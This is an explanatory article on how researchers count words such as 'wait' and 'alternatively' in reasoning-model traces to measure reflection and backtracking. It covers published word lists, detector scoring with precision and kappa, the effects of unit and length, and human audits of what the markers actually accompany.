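# Words such as "wait" and "alternatively" as detectors of backtracking and reflection in model reasoning

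## What are reflection markers, and what are they taken to show?

Reflection markers are words and phrases, such as "wait", "let me check" and "alternatively", that language models often write just before a correction, a check or a change of method. Researchers count these markers to estimate how much a model reflects, meaning how often it examines its own earlier reasoning, whether or not it then changes anything. They usually use a keyword detector, which labels a stretch of text by matching it against a fixed list of markers. This takes little compute, needs no human reader, and gives the same count for the same text no matter who runs it. Most problems with marker counts arise because the detector finds words, while researchers want to measure a behaviour.

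Keyword detectors search a model's reasoning trace, the text it writes while working towards an answer. A trace can run to thousands of tokens (word pieces). In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) found a regular order in the traces of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The trace states the problem, breaks it into parts and reaches an interim solution, then goes over that solution again, sometimes many times. "Wait" and "alternatively" often open these later rounds. Marjanović and colleagues call the traces "thoughts" but do not assume any likeness to human thought. The terms "reflection" and "hesitation" need the same caution, because they describe what happens in a text.

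### How a model comes to write "wait"

A base model is a language model that has only been through pretraining, where it learns to continue text. DeepSeek built its reasoning models from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. People often correct themselves in writing, so a base model has many chances to learn phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" before anyone trains it to reason.

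Supervised fine-tuning on traces trains a model further on worked examples, and the model learns to reproduce their wording along with their steps. DeepSeek collected about 800,000 samples, roughly 600,000 of them reasoning traces, and used them to fine-tune smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families. Those smaller models had no reinforcement learning at this stage, so when one of them writes "wait", the obvious first explanation is that it is imitating the larger model's traces.

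Reinforcement learning with a checkable reward works differently. The model writes several responses to a problem with a known answer, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the successful responses more likely. In DeepSeek's algorithm, GRPO, each response $i$ in a group gets a score that compares its reward $r_i$ with the rewards of the others:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

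Suppose a model writes 16 responses and 4 of them are right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right response scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The score applies to the whole response, so a "wait" that led the model to find a mistake is reinforced as much as a "wait" that led nowhere, if both are in responses with the right final answer.

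Developers combine these stages in different ways. Zero-RL applies reinforcement learning directly to a base model, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the standard example. For DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand long traces, some of them cleaned-up outputs of R1-Zero, and then applied reinforcement learning. It used the resulting model to help assemble the 800,000 samples, fine-tuned the original base model on them, and applied reinforcement learning again. A marker in a DeepSeek-R1 trace could therefore come from any of these stages.

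### The "aha moment"

DeepSeek's report *DeepSeek-R1*, published in January 2025, made these words famous. The company trained R1-Zero by rewarding correct final answers and adherence to a simple format, with the reasoning inside one pair of tags and the answer inside another. The prompt asked for reasoning followed by an answer, but the developers deliberately left out any instruction to reflect, to see what training alone would produce. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and its responses grew much longer.

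The report quotes an intermediate version of the model trying to find the sum of the real solutions of $\sqrt{a-\sqrt{a+x}}=x$. The model squares twice and arrives at a quartic equation. It then writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and goes back to the original equation to work through it step by step. DeepSeek read the passage as a sign that the model had learned to reevaluate its first approach and to spend more time thinking about a problem.

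The passage is weaker evidence than its reputation suggests. The quartic is correct. In the lines the report prints, the model's second attempt squares both sides and then the model proposes to square again, as it did in the first. The excerpt shows a restart, announced in a strikingly human tone, but ends before any error or new method appears.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) kept the passage in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the version that *Nature* published in September. They characterised the aha moment as a sudden increase in the use of the word "wait" during reflections, and took it to mark "a distinct change in reasoning patterns". According to an appendix to the expanded version of *DeepSeek-R1*, ten reflective words became five to seven times as frequent over training, and the use of "wait", which was almost absent early on, rose sharply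 after step 8,000. Around the same point, at step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length, and Guo and colleagues report that response length jumped as a result.

Others took up the method, which was easy to apply. OpenAI hid the traces of o1, the first prominent reasoning model, but anyone could download DeepSeek's models and read what they wrote. A quoted passage linked the word to the behaviour, and a text search could count the word. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026), a study of where "wait" in reasoning models comes from, records that two open projects on zero-RL, Open-Reasoner-Zero and SimpleRL-Zoo, each made their own list. *Decoupled Physical Modeling and Execution for Physics Reasoning* (2026) still uses the method, treating a response as reflective if it contains a single listed expression, such as "hold on" or "verify".

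### Four things that one word can accompany

Take a model that is multiplying 17 by 24. A marker could appear in its trace in at least four ways:

1. Hesitation, where the text expresses doubt or pauses and then carries on as before: "Wait, 17 times 24, okay, so I start with 17 times 20."
2. Checking that confirms, where the trace goes over an earlier result and keeps it: "Wait, let me check that: 340 plus 68 is 408, so yes, that was right."
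3. Backtracking, where the trace withdraws an earlier step or result and continues from a different point: "Wait, 17 times 4 is 68 and not 58, so the total is 408."
4. Strategy switch, where the trace changes to a different method, whether or not anything was wrong with the old one: "Alternatively, I could take 17 times 25 and subtract 17."

Confirming checks and backtracking are both reflection, because both involve examining earlier steps in the trace. Hesitation is not necessarily reflection, and a strategy switch may follow from reflection or may only add a second route to the same answer. The categories also overlap, since one sentence can contain both a withdrawn result and a change of method. All four can occur without a marker. The backtracking example, for instance, would still contain the correction without "Wait".

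Real traces mix these behaviours. In one training example in *DeepSeek-R1*, the trace for a minimisation problem begins with a geometric picture of a path made of segments. "Alternatively" then introduces a strategy switch to calculus, the method used to the end. Later, "Wait, that seems too simplified" introduces a check of a formula, which repeats five steps and ends by concluding that the formula holds. A detector with both words on its list would record the switch and the check as the same kind of event.

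*Understanding Aha Moments* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, one of the small fine-tuned models. The model computes a coefficient in a binomial expansion, writes "Wait, let me double-check my steps", and finally keeps the result. An ordinary Llama model gives the same answer, 63/400, without the remark.

Yang and colleagues also computed the average probability that a model assigned to the tokens of each sentence. Sentences with "Wait" or "Is that possible?" generally had lower averages than sentences that restated the puzzle. They interpret low probability as uncertainty, which is plausible. But a sentence that repeats given facts is easy to predict from the prompt, while a conversational aside can be worded in many ways. Low probability may reflect the variety of possible wordings as much as doubt about the answer.

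*AhaPro* (2026), a benchmark built on rebus puzzles, treats reflective expressions, failed checks, conflicts and changes of answer only as signs of a candidate insight. A candidate qualifies only if the trace has an earlier state to revise, an identifiable trigger, a revision of something central, and explicit evidence for it. None of the confirming checks above would qualify. The famous R1-Zero passage, as printed, would probably fail too, because it has an earlier state but no visible revision.

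The choice of standard affects conclusions. The physics paper applied its word search to 500 responses and found more of the listed expressions in the baseline model than in a version fine-tuned to set up the physical system first. It suggested that the baseline relies more on "explicit self-revision". But a model can write "let me check" or "verify" whether it goes on to confirm a step or revise it, and the count does not distinguish the two.

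### How to score a detector

Researchers test a detector by comparing its labels with those of a careful reader. The reader is usually a person but sometimes a judge model, a language model prompted to label behaviour in another model's trace. The following example uses invented counts. A reader has checked 1,000 sentences and found 50 that backtrack.

| | Reader: backtracks | Reader: does not | Total |
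|---|---|---|---|
| Detector fires | 30 | 50 | 80 |
| Detector does not fire | 20 | 900 | 920 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The 50 flagged sentences without backtracking are false positives, and the 20 cases of backtracking that the detector doesn't flag are misses. Precision is the share of flagged sentences that contain backtracking, here 30 of 80, or 37.5%. Recall is the share of backtracking cases that the detector flags, here 30 of 50, or 60%.

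Accuracy, the share of all sentences labelled correctly, is 930 of 1,000, or 93%. A detector that never fires would miss every case of backtracking but have a higher accuracy, 95%, because it would be right about the 950 sentences without backtracking. When a behaviour is rare, nearly all of the accuracy comes from sentences where it doesn't occur.

Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this by measuring agreement beyond chance:

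$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, 0.93 in the table, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if two labellers assigned labels at random, each at their own overall rate. The detector fires on 8% of sentences and the reader marks 5%, so they would agree by chance on 0.08 × 0.05 + 0.92 × 0.95 = 0.878 of them. That gives κ = 0.052 / 0.122, or about 0.43, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level, the exact score of the detector that never fires.

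These figures depend on how often the model backtracks as well as on the word list. If half of the sentences in the traces backtracked, and the detector kept the same recall and the same rate of false alarms on the other sentences, its precision would rise from 37.5% to about 92%, and kappa would change to about 0.55. A precision measured on one model or one kind of problem may therefore not hold for another.

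It also matters whether judges score whole traces or individual events. *AhaPro* reports that two judge models, GPT-5.5 and Qwen 3.8 Max, agreed 89.7% of the time on whether a trace contains a substantive aha. For individual events, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 76.7%. These figures come from only 50 traces, and the agreement percentage does not correct for chance.

A detector can also report the correct total when many of its labels are wrong. If the detector in the table had produced 20 false positives instead of 50, it would have reported 50 cases of backtracking. That matches the true number, but two in five of those detections would have been wrong.

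### Two questions to keep apart

Arguments about "wait" tend to run together two questions that need different evidence:

- Does the word identify the behaviour? To answer this, someone has to read the passages in which the word appears and a sample of those in which it does not, and compare.
- Does more of the word mean better or newly learned reasoning? Here the evidence has to come from comparisons between models, or between stages of one model's training, and from whether the answers improve.

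Even if a detector of backtracking were perfect, a doubling of its count during reinforcement learning would not show that training taught the model to backtrack, or that the extra backtracking helps. The model might have backtracked competently before training and merely do it more often now. Both possibilities are plausible given *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which found "wait" and apparent self-reflection in DeepSeek-V3-Base before any reinforcement learning, and reports that the more frequent self-reflection in R1-Zero did not necessarily go with higher accuracy.

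Models can also reflect without using these markers. Yang and colleagues mention a replication of R1-style training in which the model learned to correct itself without the "Wait, wait" tone. A search for "wait" could have missed that change. They also found more of the human-like tone on harder problems, where wrong answers are more common. A researcher who compares traces with and without the word could therefore conclude that reflection does harm, when the harder problems account for both the extra markers and the extra errors.

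## How does a keyword detector work, and how much does the word list matter?

A keyword detector can be a few lines of code. Its results depend heavily on which markers are on its list, what unit of text it labels and how it adds up the labels.

### From trace to count

Most detectors work in five steps:

1. Normalise the spelling. The program converts the text to lower case, so that "Wait" and "wait" count as the same word, and may also unify hyphens and apostrophes.
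2. Split the trace into units. Reasoning models tend to leave a blank line between steps, so Yan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *ReflCtrl*, cut there. Others use shorter units, or leave the response whole.
3. Search each unit for the markers on the list.
4. Label the unit. One match is usually enough, and further matches in the same unit change nothing.
5. Add up the labels and divide by the number of units, responses, questions or tokens.

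Small decisions about spelling and matching change the count. If the program deletes hyphens, "re-check" correctly matches "recheck", but "double-check" becomes "doublecheck" and no longer matches "double check". If it replaces hyphens with spaces, "double-check" matches, but "re-check" becomes "re check" and does not. A search for the letters of "wait" also finds "await" and "waiting time". Restricting the search to whole words avoids that, but then the entry "reconsider" misses "reconsidering". With either kind of search, the entry "reevaluate" misses "reevaluating", which drops the final "e".

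Yan and colleagues print a trace in which one paragraph begins "Wait, let me double-check my steps". The paragraph contains two of their four markers but counts only once. It doesn't match another of the four, "let me check", because "double-" comes between "me" and "check".

### The published lists

Published lists disagree most about "wait". Liu and colleagues left it out because "wait" and "try again" produced frequent false positives in the base models they studied, whose output often drifts off topic. Nearly all of their 15 entries refer explicitly to taking a second look. *From Emergence to Control* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) puts "wait" first in a list of 17.

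*SRPO* (Kwaipilot team at Kuaishou, 2025), a report on reinforcement learning for mathematics and code, added "but" and "maybe" to the word list. *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sorted its markers by behaviour.

| Source | Markers | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Phrases: check again, double-check, go over the steps, think again, verify again. Single words: reanalyze, reassess, recheck, reconsider, rethink, reevaluation, and both reevaluate and reexamine with or without a hyphen | Response, then question |
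| Zhu and colleagues | wait; check, consider, evaluate, examine, think or try, each followed by "again"; recheck, reconsider, reevaluate, reexamine and rethink, each with or without a hyphen | Response |
| Yan and colleagues | wait, let me check, double-check, alternatively | Paragraph |
| Zhang and colleagues | Reflection: hold on, let me check, make sure, seems right, think again, verify, wait, 's correct, 's incorrect. Backtracking: alternatively, another way (or approach, method, solution, strategy, technique), think differently | Reasoning step |
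| *SRPO* | Recheck: recheck, reevaluate, reexamine, rethink, double check and similar. Hesitation: wait, but, maybe, aha. Explore: another way (or approach, method), but how, hold on | Response |

*DeepSeek-R1* counted ten reflective words chosen by three experts and found that their counts rose during training. Experts can choose words quickly, but they can easily include words that a model seldom writes and miss others that it writes often.

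A single word on the list can produce most of a detector's matches. Zhu and colleagues ran their detector on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small fine-tuned model, as it solved MATH500, a benchmark of 500 competition problems. "Wait" made up about 97.2% of the detections, so deleting it would have left roughly one detection in 36. The high share shows that "wait" is far more common than the other 16 entries. Zhu and colleagues took it as a sign that the word reliably indicates reflection, but the share would be just as high if most of those "wait"s were verbal habit.

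The word lists of Liu and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues are less alike than they look. They share nine entries, but both count spellings that differ only in hyphenation as separate entries. Counting each term once reduces Liu and colleagues' list from 15 entries to 13 and Zhu and colleagues' list from 17 to 12.

Vocabulary also varies between model families. Liu and colleagues counted their terms in 40,000 responses from each model. They sampled eight responses to each of 500 questions at each of ten temperatures, a setting that controls how random the output is. "Re-evaluate", "re-examine" and "verify again" never appeared in responses from the DeepSeek family, while Llama models often wrote "think again". Liu and colleagues suspect that differences in the pretraining data explain this. A word list based on one family's output may therefore undercount reflection in another's.

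Papers also group the words differently. Marjanović and colleagues treat both "wait" and "alternatively" as signs that a model is reconsidering earlier text, and Yan and colleagues count both as reflection. Zhang and colleagues put "wait" under reflection and "alternatively" under backtracking. By the definitions used so far, their backtracking group mostly describes strategy switches, since its phrases introduce another method and none indicates a mistake. Zhang and colleagues count "hold on" as reflection, while *SRPO* counts it as exploration. The *SRPO* groups also overlap, because any text that matches "but how" also matches "but".

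There is a good case for keeping the reflection and backtracking groups separate, because a merged count can hide differences between them. Zhang and colleagues altered the internal activations of the same small DeepSeek model to make its answers more confident. They took their main labels from a judge model and used the keywords as a cross-check. On AIME 2025 problems, the model's reflection steps fell by 63%, from 90.5 to 33.8, and its backtracking steps fell by 83%, from 35.5 to 5.9.

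### One trace under three lists

In the constructed trace below, each paragraph is labelled with what it does. The model has to find the price of 18 pens at a shop that sells them at £2 for a pack of three and takes 10% off the bill.

| | Paragraph | What it does | Liu and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues | Yan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 pens at £2 each cost £36. | First attempt | – | – | – |
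| 2 | Wait, £2 buys three pens. That makes 6 packs, so the answer is £12. | Backtracking | – | wait | wait |
| 3 | Alternatively, each pen costs £2/3, and 18 of them cost £12. | Strategy switch | – | – | alternatively |
| 4 | Let me double-check the packs: 6 × 3 = 18. That's correct. | Confirming check | double-check | – | double-check |
| 5 | I left out the discount, so the answer is £10.80. | Backtracking | – | – | – |
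| 6 | Wait, so 18 pens cost £10.80. | Hesitation | – | wait | wait |
| | Paragraphs flagged | | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Depending on the word list, the detector flags one, two or four of the same six paragraphs. The lists of Liu and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues share nine entries but flag none of the same paragraphs. If the unit is the whole response, all three lists give a count of one reflective response, which hides their disagreement.

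Now replace both "Wait"s with "Hold on". The reasoning is the same, but the counts become one, zero and two.

On the original wording, Zhang and colleagues' list would flag the same four paragraphs as Yan and colleagues' list, provided it uses the same apostrophe character as "That's correct" in the text. It would label paragraph 3 as backtracking and the other three as reflection. But paragraph 3 confirms the £12, and the backtracking is in paragraph 2, which takes back the £36.

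### How the underthinking study located switches

A word list can also be the first stage of a detector, with a judge model making the final decision. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* to study what they call underthinking, where a reasoning model drops a promising approach too early. This required dividing each response into "thoughts", or stretches that follow one approach.

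The researchers first read responses from the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview and collected expressions that signalled a change of thought. They then used another model, Llama-3.3-70B, to find every such expression in a response and classify it as a real change or only a matter of style. Only the real changes counted as boundaries between thoughts, so a response with 25 thoughts has 24 switches.

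Wang and colleagues give "alternatively" as an example of a switching term. In their procedure, the word marks a possible boundary, which the judge accepts or rejects, whereas Yan and colleagues treat the word alone as enough. The judge can discard a false match, but it is less likely to add a switch made in unlisted words, because it is instructed to look for the listed expressions. Those expressions came from one model's output, but Wang and colleagues also applied the procedure to DeepSeek-R1.

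The boundaries matter for more than the count, because Wang and colleagues build their underthinking score on them. For each response with a wrong final answer, they work out what share of the text came after the first promising thought:

$$u = \frac{T - S}{T}$$

Here $T$ is the length of the response in tokens, and $S$ is the number of tokens up to the end of the first thought that could have led to the right answer. If a response has no such thought, $S = T$ and $u$ is 0. The underthinking score is the average of $u$ over these responses. In the paper's main example, the first thought was sound and ended at token 411 of 7,681, so the response scores $7270/7681$, or about 0.946. If the detector had missed some early boundaries and placed the end of the first thought at token 2,000, the same response would score 0.74, and the model would appear to have stayed with its good idea for longer.

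Wang and colleagues used two other models to judge whether a thought could have led to the right answer, and these judges were right about 82% of the time on 90 test cases. They took the final thought of each response as given in that test, so it does not measure how accurately Llama-3.3-70B placed the boundaries between thoughts.

### Paragraph, response or question

The unit of text that a detector labels can change a result as much as the word list. Zhu and colleagues label whole responses, and by that measure the small DeepSeek model reflects in almost 100% of them, against 0.6% for the Qwen model they compare it with. This is enough to show that the two models write differently, but it could not distinguish two reasoning models that both put a "wait" in nearly every response, even if one wrote it ten times as often.

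Liu and colleagues also count by question. They drew eight responses to each question and marked the question as positive if at least one of the eight showed reflection. Suppose that 5% of responses match, independently of each other. The chance that at least one of eight matches is

$$1 - 0.95^8 \approx 0.34$$

so a model that reflects in one response out of 20 appears to reflect on a third of the questions. If 1% of responses match, 8% of questions are positive; at 20% of responses it is 83% of questions, and at 50% it is over 99%. A doubling from 5% to 10% of responses would show up clearly, as a rise from 34% to 57% of questions. A doubling from 50% to 100% would hardly register.

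Real responses to the same question are unlikely to be independent, since some questions prompt more checking than others. In the extreme case, every response to 5% of the questions matches and no other response does, so only 5% of the questions are positive. A published figure of 34% of questions could therefore come from a model that reflects in 5% of its responses, in 34% of them, or anywhere in between. Counting by question suited Liu and colleagues, who wanted to know whether base models reflect at all before reinforcement learning, but it is a poor way to measure how much they reflect.

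Even with the same word list and the same traces, the share of text flagged depends on whether it is measured in paragraphs or tokens. Yan and colleagues ran the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems. Their detector flagged 23.4% of the paragraphs, but those paragraphs held 40.4% of the tokens. (The token figure leaves out paragraphs that state the final answer.) The flagged paragraphs must have been about twice as long as the others. The model may write more when it checks its work, but part of the difference could arise because a long paragraph has more places for a marker to occur. The label then covers the whole paragraph, including any ordinary calculation around the marker.

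Figures from a single paper can be hard to reconcile. For an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on GSM8K, Yan and colleagues report that about 33% of steps are reflective in one analysis, while their keywords flag about 16% in another. The traces average around 38 steps in the first analysis and 28 in the second, so they may have used different samples or split the traces into steps differently.

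### Longer responses contain more markers

A model that writes more will write more of almost every word. Take an invented model that produces one marker for every 2,000 tokens, scattered at random, and let its responses become eight times as long:

| Response length | Markers per response | Markers per 1,000 tokens | Responses with at least one marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 tokens | 0.25 | 0.5 | 22% |
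| 4,000 tokens | 2 | 0.5 | 86% |

The last column follows from $1 - e^{-m}$, where $m$ is the average number of markers per response. By two of the three measures the model now reflects far more, but a passage of a given length is as likely to contain a marker as before. If the longer responses had 1.2 markers each, the count per response would still be almost five times as high as before, while the rate per 1,000 tokens would fall to 0.3.

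Liu and colleagues found that correct responses to MATH questions averaged 621 characters for DeepSeek-V3-Base and 4,965 for R1-Zero, an eightfold increase. DeepSeek's count of reflective words rose five- to sevenfold during R1-Zero's training. If this was a count per response, and if length grew about as much on the problems DeepSeek used, the words may have become no more frequent per character.

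*SRPO* counts a response as an "aha response" if it contains at least one of its markers, and reports that reflection became more frequent over training. The responses also became longer, which may explain some of the increase, since a longer text is more likely to contain a marker as common as "but".

In the underthinking study, length accounts for much of the difference but not all of it. Wang and colleagues report that reasoning models switched thoughts 418% more often in incorrect responses than in correct ones, and used 225% more tokens. That is 5.18 times the switches in 3.25 times the text, or roughly 1.6 times as many switches per token. (A ratio of averages like this one is only approximate.)

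Dividing by tokens can also overcorrect for length. Wang and colleagues attribute the extra length of the incorrect responses to the switching itself, since every new approach takes space to set out. If they are right, the rate per token understates the difference, because the switches also raise the token count. A paper that gives the count per response, the rate per 1,000 tokens and the average length lets readers see how far the conclusion depends on the choice of measure.

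A limit on response length also affects the count, because it cuts off any later text. Zhu and colleagues allowed up to 32,784 tokens to avoid losing late reflections. A much lower limit would have reduced the number of markers per response, especially on problems where the model's responses ran longest.

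## How often does a marker appear where nothing is reconsidered?

In one small audit, ten readers examined 27 uses of "wait" from a partly trained model and judged 15 reflective, so nearly half of a detector's matches on the word would have been false positives.

Whether a marker is a false positive depends on which behaviour a researcher wants to measure. A marker that introduces a check confirming an earlier result is a correct detection of reflection but a false positive for backtracking.

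| Use of the marker | Example | Reflection? | Backtracking? | Strategy switch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal use | "Passengers wait 12 minutes for a bus." | No | No | No |
| Planned repetition | "increase k and check again" | No | No | No |
| Off-topic or broken text | "wait" in a string of unrelated words | No | No | No |
| Repeated marker | the second word of "Wait, wait" | Already counted | Already counted | Already counted |
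| Restatement | "Wait, 2 is 2/1." | Doubtful | No | No |
| List of options | "We could factorise or, alternatively, complete the square." | No | No | No |
| Second method, same answer | "Alternatively, 17 × 25 − 17 = 408, as before." | Yes | No | Yes |
| Affirming check | "Wait, let me check: 340 + 68 = 408. Yes." | Yes | No | No |

Models wrote the examples with k, "Wait, wait" and 2/1. The others are constructed.

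### Literal and planned uses

Liu and colleagues found a false positive even with their strict word list. The problem is to find the smallest positive multiple of 23 that is 4 more than a multiple of 89. The response describes a search that starts with the smallest possible k, tests 23k, and if it fails, says to "increase k and check again". "Check again" is on the list, so the detector marks the response as reflective. But here the phrase means testing a new value, and no earlier step is reconsidered. The failed values are part of the method, not mistakes, and the search would go through 34 of them before reaching the answer at k = 35, since 23 × 35 = 805 = 9 × 89 + 4.

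Judge models can also mistake a search through candidates for self-reflection. One question asks for the greatest multiple of 3 below 500 that is also a multiple of 4. The response tries 496, finds that it is not divisible by 3, and moves on to 492. GPT-4o-mini labelled this as self-reflection, which Liu and colleagues counted as an error. The label is partly defensible because the text does reject a candidate, but rejecting candidates was part of the method from the start.

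"Wait" is also an ordinary verb, so in a problem about a bus queue, it may appear in a trace just because the question is restated. A detector could avoid most such matches by accepting "wait" only at the start of a sentence, but it would then miss "But wait".

### Broken and repeated text

Base models sometimes go off topic or produce strings of unrelated tokens, and a marker can appear there by chance. Liu and colleagues prompt their judge model to put off-topic, incoherent and very repetitive responses in a separate category, so a stray marker in one of them does not count.

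Liu and colleagues left "wait" and "try again" off their list of 15 keywords because of such false positives. As a result, none of the keywords appear in the lines they print as an example of an aha moment in a base model. In those lines, DeepSeek-V3-Base, working on a question about Pascal's triangle, wrote "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again" and then gave a correct formula for the number of entries in the first n rows.

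False matches matter most when the marker is rare. *Inherited, Not Invented* reports seven matches for "wait" in 1.5 million tokens from a Mistral model after zero-RL, and none from its base model. A few were "But wait!", written after the final answer, and the rest were in degenerate text. None marked a change in the reasoning. A reader who saw only the counts might conclude that training had introduced a little reflection.

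A model can also get stuck in a loop. *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) shows a response that reaches the right answer, 49, and then confirms it over and over. The probability the model gave to each confirmation's opening word rose as the loop went on. The team removed repetitive endings before analysing opening words, because the loops distorted the statistics.

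Loops may also explain why the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo-3, an open model, wrote "wait" more often at a lower sampling temperature after zero-RL, since low temperatures tend to encourage repetition. *Inherited, Not Invented* reports about 12 "wait"s per 1,000 tokens at a temperature of 1.0. At 0.6, the model wrote 76.5, or one in every 13 tokens, and 29% of its responses reached the length limit.

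Counting only finished responses removes many loops, but its effect on the marker rate is hard to predict. For one small fine-tuned model with a limit of 8,192 tokens, excluding unfinished responses lowered the rate from 9.13 to 6.32 per 1,000 tokens. With the same limit and an extended context window, the rate rose from 6.82 to 7.52 when they were excluded.

Short chains of "wait" are a milder form of repetition. The "Wait, wait. Wait." in the R1-Zero passage produces three matches for one restart. A detector that labels whole paragraphs usually counts a chain once, while a word count includes every repeat. During OLMo-3's zero-RL training, such repeats rose from 117.6 to 213.0 per 1,000 occurrences of "wait". Counting each chain once would lower the total by about 12% at the start of training and 21% at the end, so the repeats modestly exaggerate the word's growth.

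*Inherited, Not Invented* compares OLMo-3's solutions to one problem before and after this training. The first trace has 2,162 tokens and 10 "wait"s, and the second has 2,764 tokens and 36. Those 36 include nine chains, so there are at most 27 separate uses. Before training, the model wrote questions such as "Wait, is that correct?" Afterwards it also wrote "Wait, 2 is 2/1", which restates a value that was already right.

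### Lists and second methods after "alternatively"

"Alternatively" produces different errors. The model may name two possible methods before starting either, as in the table's example about factorising. This is planning, because the model has not yet started a method it could abandon.

A model may also finish a calculation and then confirm the result by another method. If it has already found that 17 × 24 = 408, "Alternatively, 17 × 25 − 17 = 408" is both a strategy switch and a check, but it does not retract the first result.

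A reader has to look at what follows the word to tell these cases apart. If the trace never carries out the second method, it hasn't switched, and if the second method gives the same result, it hasn't corrected anything. The judge model in the underthinking study would probably reject the list of options and accept the second calculation as a real change of thought. That would suit a study of switching, but it would overcount corrections.

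### A human audit of "wait"

*Inherited, Not Invented* reports a human audit of "wait" in OLMo-3. The model's developers pretrained it on general text, then mid-trained it on data that included reasoning traces. Ten annotators with PhD-level training in related fields examined 27 occurrences of "wait" from each stage. The audit was blind, and the annotators saw no suggested answers. They agreed on one label for each occurrence through discussion.

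| | After the first pretraining stage | After mid-training |
|---|---|---|
| "Wait" per 1,000 tokens | 0.04 | 4.03 |
| Occurrences examined | 27 | 27 |
| Judged reflective | 2 (7%) | 15 (56%) |
| 95% interval | 2–23% | 37–72% |
| Implied reflective uses per 1,000 tokens | 0.003 | 2.2 |

The intervals (by Wilson's method) and the last row follow by arithmetic from the published figures.

The sample is too small to give a useful estimate of precision for the mid-trained model. The interval ranges from most matches being false positives to nearly three-quarters being correct. The researchers had decided in advance to describe the mid-training uses as reflective only if at least 75% of them qualified. The measured share was lower, so the paper's main text reports only how often the word occurs.

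The annotators agreed on their labels through discussion, so the study has no measure of how often they would have agreed independently. The intervals treat the 27 occurrences as independent and would be wider if several came from the same response.

The difference between the stages is much clearer than either percentage. After the first stage, the model solved almost none of the test problems, so its traces contained little reasoning to reconsider. The word then became about 100 times as frequent, and a larger share of its uses were reflective. False positives do not always exaggerate a trend, and here the raw count understated the growth in reflective uses.

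Accepting "wait" only at the start of a sentence would not have removed most of the errors. After mid-training, 88.6% of all occurrences opened a sentence, so at most 11.4% can have been verbs in mid-sentence. The panel rejected 44% of its sample, so unless that sample was unusual, most of the rejected uses opened a sentence, as a genuine reflection would.

The audit covers one model partway through its training. After zero-RL, the same model wrote "wait" soon after 25.4% of passages with no planted error. That figure doesn't measure precision either, because a model can sensibly check a passage that turns out to be sound.

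*Inherited, Not Invented* also used a judge model to estimate how often a revision follows within two sentences of a marker. The estimates were 51% for the OLMo-3 base model and about 9% for the reasoning model QwQ-32B. Neither estimate can safely be used as the markers' precision, because the judge greatly overcounted revisions for the OLMo-3 base model. It estimated that 26.0% of sentences were revisions, compared with 1.3% based on the human panel's labels.

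The panel's figure cannot be used as the precision of "alternatively", which fails as a detector in different ways. Neither *Inherited, Not Invented* nor the work of Liu, Shen and colleagues measured that precision.

### Checks that only affirm

Liu, Shen and colleagues call checks that confirm earlier work self-affirmation reflections, and treat them as largely redundant.

They labelled the passages in three steps:

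1. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B solved 500 problems from the MATH training set, once each, and the researchers split its traces into reasoning steps.
2. A judge model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, decided whether each step was reflective, with help from an existing method for classifying steps.
3. For each reflective step, the judge read the preceding steps, the reflection itself and the text up to the next reflection. It then answered whether the result affirmed the earlier content.

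This procedure has an advantage over a keyword detector because the judge sees how the check turned out. It was 80.6% accurate when tested against the researchers' own labels for the responses to 20 problems. Many affirmations contain a phrase such as "that's correct", but those that only repeat an earlier conclusion were harder for the judge to recognise.

How much the accuracy figure means depends on what share of reflections affirm earlier work. If four in five did, a judge that always answered "yes" would score 80%.

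Liu, Shen and colleagues describe self-affirming reflections as pervasive, even in models that other researchers had trained to give shorter answers. The judge they used gets roughly one label in five wrong, which would affect any percentage based on those labels. *Inherited, Not Invented* cites a similar finding by Kang, Deng and colleagues in *First Try Matters* (2025), that reflections after a model has given an answer mostly confirm it.

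"Wait" stood out among the words that opened these passages, and Liu, Shen and colleagues chose it as the main target of their experiments. Other passages opened with "But", and in 38% of those the next word was "wait". A search for "wait" anywhere in a sentence would find that 38% but miss the rest, unless "wait" came later in the sentence. A list that includes "but" would catch all the passages that open with "But", along with every ordinary "but" in the trace.

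Affirming reflections can start with the same word as other reflections, so the opening word alone does not distinguish them. The probability the model gave that word was more informative. On average, it was lower for affirming reflections than for others.

The researchers also returned to a sample of reflections and had the model continue from each of the eight most probable next words. Where the original passage had been an affirmation, the continuations varied more, and some carried on with the solution instead of reflecting. The model could easily have skipped many of these checks, and blocking low-probability "wait"s shortened its responses with little change in accuracy. But the probabilities of "Wait" in the two groups overlap, so any cut-off would put some passages in the wrong group. Saved traces also don't normally include the token probabilities that such a detector would need.

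Labelling a check as redundant is harder than labelling it as affirming. In the example that opens the paper, a model has to arrange three maths books and five English books on a shelf, keeping each subject together. It writes "Wait, but in the first approach", returns to an earlier calculation, arrives at 4,320, and writes "Yes, that's correct."

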